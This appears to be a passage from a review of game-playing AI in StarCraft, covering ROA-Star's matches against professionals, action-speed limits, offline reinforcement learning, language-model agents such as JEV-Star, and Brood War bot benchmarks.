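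Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals did not find a strategy that could continuously beat the agent, but they also report that ROA-Star led every opponent at first and that its win rate then fell. A player who trailed early and finished at 10–10 must have won most of the later games, so twenty games were enough for at least two professionals to start getting the better of it. ROA-Star held up fairly well, though not completely, in this test of repeated play, which DeepMind had never run.

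The limits on these agents also differed from those on the Nature version.

| Agent | Camera restriction | Speed limit | Average APM | Peak APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, Nature version | Yes | 22 non-duplicate actions in 5 seconds | 200–259 | 1,192 (Zerg) |
| TStarBot-X | No | None described | 232 | 609 |
| SCC | No | Only its reaction delays | About 400 | Below 1,000 |
| ROA-Star | None described | At most one action every 3 game updates | Below 240 | Below 800 |

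The teams may not have measured peak APM in the same way, but SCC was clearly the fastest on average. Wang and colleagues call its speed comparable to top human players'. Huang and colleagues object that SCC was much faster than humans because it had no APM limit. The Nature paper's Terran opponents on Battle.net averaged 260 APM, which supports the objection, although some professionals average more.

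ROA-Star's own rule allows up to 37 actions in five seconds. That lies between the January version's 50 and the Nature version's 22.

The interface a program uses also affects all these comparisons. An early version of the TStarBot-X team's program had to spend one action on selecting units and another on giving them an order, as people do. After imitation learning, about half of its actions were effective. When the team let it select and order in a single step, as AlphaStar does, the share rose to between 80% and 85%. On the ladder, 81% to 92% of AlphaStar's actions were effective, compared with 65% to 71% of people's. Part of AlphaStar's efficiency therefore comes from its interface, and a limit on actions alone does not remove this advantage.

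ROA-Star's games against herO are the closest any of these three agents came to beating a top professional under human-like limits. The games covered one race and one map, under a looser speed limit than the Nature version's, and a 3–2 score could easily be luck. Serral was playing without his own equipment or a warm-up when AlphaStar beat him four times at BlizzCon. Neither result shows that a program can beat the best StarCraft II players under the Nature version's limits when they are properly prepared.

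### Learning from replays alone

DeepMind later studied how well an agent can learn to play without playing any training games. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed collection of recorded games, which avoids most of the computation. Mathieu and colleagues used 1.4 million ladder games, about 30 years of play, to train one network for all three races and ten maps.

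Many standard methods failed on this data. Agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action and picks the highest, won no games against the strongest built-in bot that doesn't cheat. The methods that did better than plain imitation all stayed close to the human games. They first estimated what people would do in each situation and how often people won from there, then used the win estimates to make modest improvements to the predicted actions.

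The best agent adapted MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and uses it to look ahead. The agent's network predicts how its internal summary of the game would change after an action. Before each move, the agent samples a few actions from its policy, uses these predictions to look ahead, and favors the actions that lead to better positions. This search raised its Elo rating from 1,425 to 1,578. Search can therefore help in StarCraft II, although neither a scripted simulator nor an exact copy of the board had made it possible for AlphaStar.

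The gain did not carry over to training. When the team trained the policy to imitate the search results, the policy soon collapsed onto a few actions whose value the network overestimated. The same cycle of search and learning had produced AlphaGo Zero in Go, but the StarCraft agent had no new games to correct its mistakes, so it reinforced them.

The paper's main result is a 90% win rate for its best offline agent against a weaker version of AlphaStar Supervised, which had learned only by imitating people. This version used a single network for all three races and was rated 1,171. The original AlphaStar Supervised used a separate network for each race, fine-tuned on strong players' games, and was rated 1,545, only 33 points below the new agent. AlphaStar Final was rated 2,968, and by the usual Elo formula the new agent would win about one game in 3,000 against it. AlphaStar Final had used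 several orders of magnitude more computing power, so the gap reflects both the extra computation and what an agent can learn only by playing.

### Language models as players

Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models play StarCraft II. The models' training data includes a lot of text about the game, and researchers usually don't train them further to play it. But the models are too slow to control individual units, and they work with text. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes SwarmBrain, an early attempt that used low-level control, and a later shift towards strategy.

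That shift came with TextStarCraft II, introduced in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023). The program turns the game state into text and summarizes series of these reports so that the language model can decide faster. The model answers with high-level commands. *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar environment built on DeepMind's Python package. In the simple baseline in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), the model receives a description of the current state, a few lines of advice, such as to produce workers and concentrate its forces, and a request for commands that the game can carry out immediately. It replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

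Researchers usually measure progress against the game's built-in opponents. The strongest one that does not cheat is level 7, the Elite bot. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) reports that most models tested in TextStarCraft II surpassed level 5. In its main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo won 12 of 20 games at that level. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) trained a model to predict, in text, what a player would see after taking an action. The agent drafts an action, simulates the result and revises its choice. This method raised its win rate by 30% at level 5, 15% at level 6 and 30% at level 7.

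In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) beat level 7 with two models that had no special training in StarCraft. JEV picks one command at a time from a list, typically responding in 0.42 seconds. The other model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, sets longer-term goals about once a minute. Ordinary code chooses where to put buildings and carries out the details of each order.

Without the planner, JEV could not win within 20 minutes against level 2, and it never built a second base. This was partly because the list of commands offered a new base only when the player had enough minerals, and JEV kept spending them on cheaper things first. GPT-6 could reserve minerals for the base, and the code then hid less important purchases until there were enough. The combined system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7 and cost about $3.71 per game. At level 8, where the opponent can see the whole map,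 it lost its only game without launching an attack.

JEV-Star gave about 17 commands a minute, not counting decisions to wait, so it wins by planning rather than speed. It did much worse when it had to control each unit, winning seven of 105 small battles, compared with three for JEV alone. Ma and colleagues also improved the interface from one version to the next, so the planner may not explain all of the improvement.

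These results do not translate into a ladder rating. A rating depends on games against rated people, who vary widely and adapt, while a built-in bot follows a script. JEV-Star played only Protoss against Zerg on one map, and two wins at level 7 are too few to establish a reliable win rate. Some tests also pause the game while the model chooses its actions, including *Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering many video games. *Orak* publishes Elo ratings, but these come from seven language models playing each other and do not measure their strength against people. AlphaStar's imitating network is a better comparison. In 2019 it won 96% of its games against level 7 and still ranked far below Grandmaster. However, that network had learned from 971,000 human games, whereas JEV-Star needed no training for the game.

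### Two tests in Brood War

The older StarCraft remains popular with bot programmers, and two projects there in 2026 address questions that AlphaStar left open.

Pluto's developers reportedly trained it from scratch, which bears on whether an agent needs to learn from human games. The *Pluto* repository describes one neural network, trained by self-play reinforcement learning, that plays all three races and controls both the economy and the fighting. AlphaStar used a separate network for each race. Pluto decides what to do every six frames, about four times a second.

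Some human knowledge may still have entered Pluto through its openings. It chooses from a list of named build orders and uses its win-loss record against each opponent to favour those that have worked. This also gives it a simple way to adapt between games, which AlphaStar lacked. Pluto is a promising sign that self-play can replace imitation in a StarCraft game, but its repository contains only the program, without training code or match results, so it doesn't show how strong the player is. Brood War is a different game, so success there would not prove that the method works in StarCraft II.

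The other project, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published on 15 October, has language models write a bot instead of playing the game themselves. Each model has one hour to program a Protoss bot in C++, starting from a bot that only mines. It can play practice games, read the logs and improve its code, but it has no internet access. Each model does this five times, and the finished bots play on three maps against established bots written by people.

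GPT-6 Astra came first among nine models, yet its bots won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. That is about 19 wins in 270 games, with 18 games for each pair of bots. The best predictor of a model's score was how much it had practised against strong opponents during the hour. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring close to third place after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

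The one-hour limit is severe, and the benchmark measures programming under time pressure more than skill at StarCraft. McPheeters points out that conditions are easier than in real bot tournaments because the games use only three two-player maps. The human-written bots were developed for much longer, so the 7% is not evidence of how well a model would do with weeks to work on its bot.
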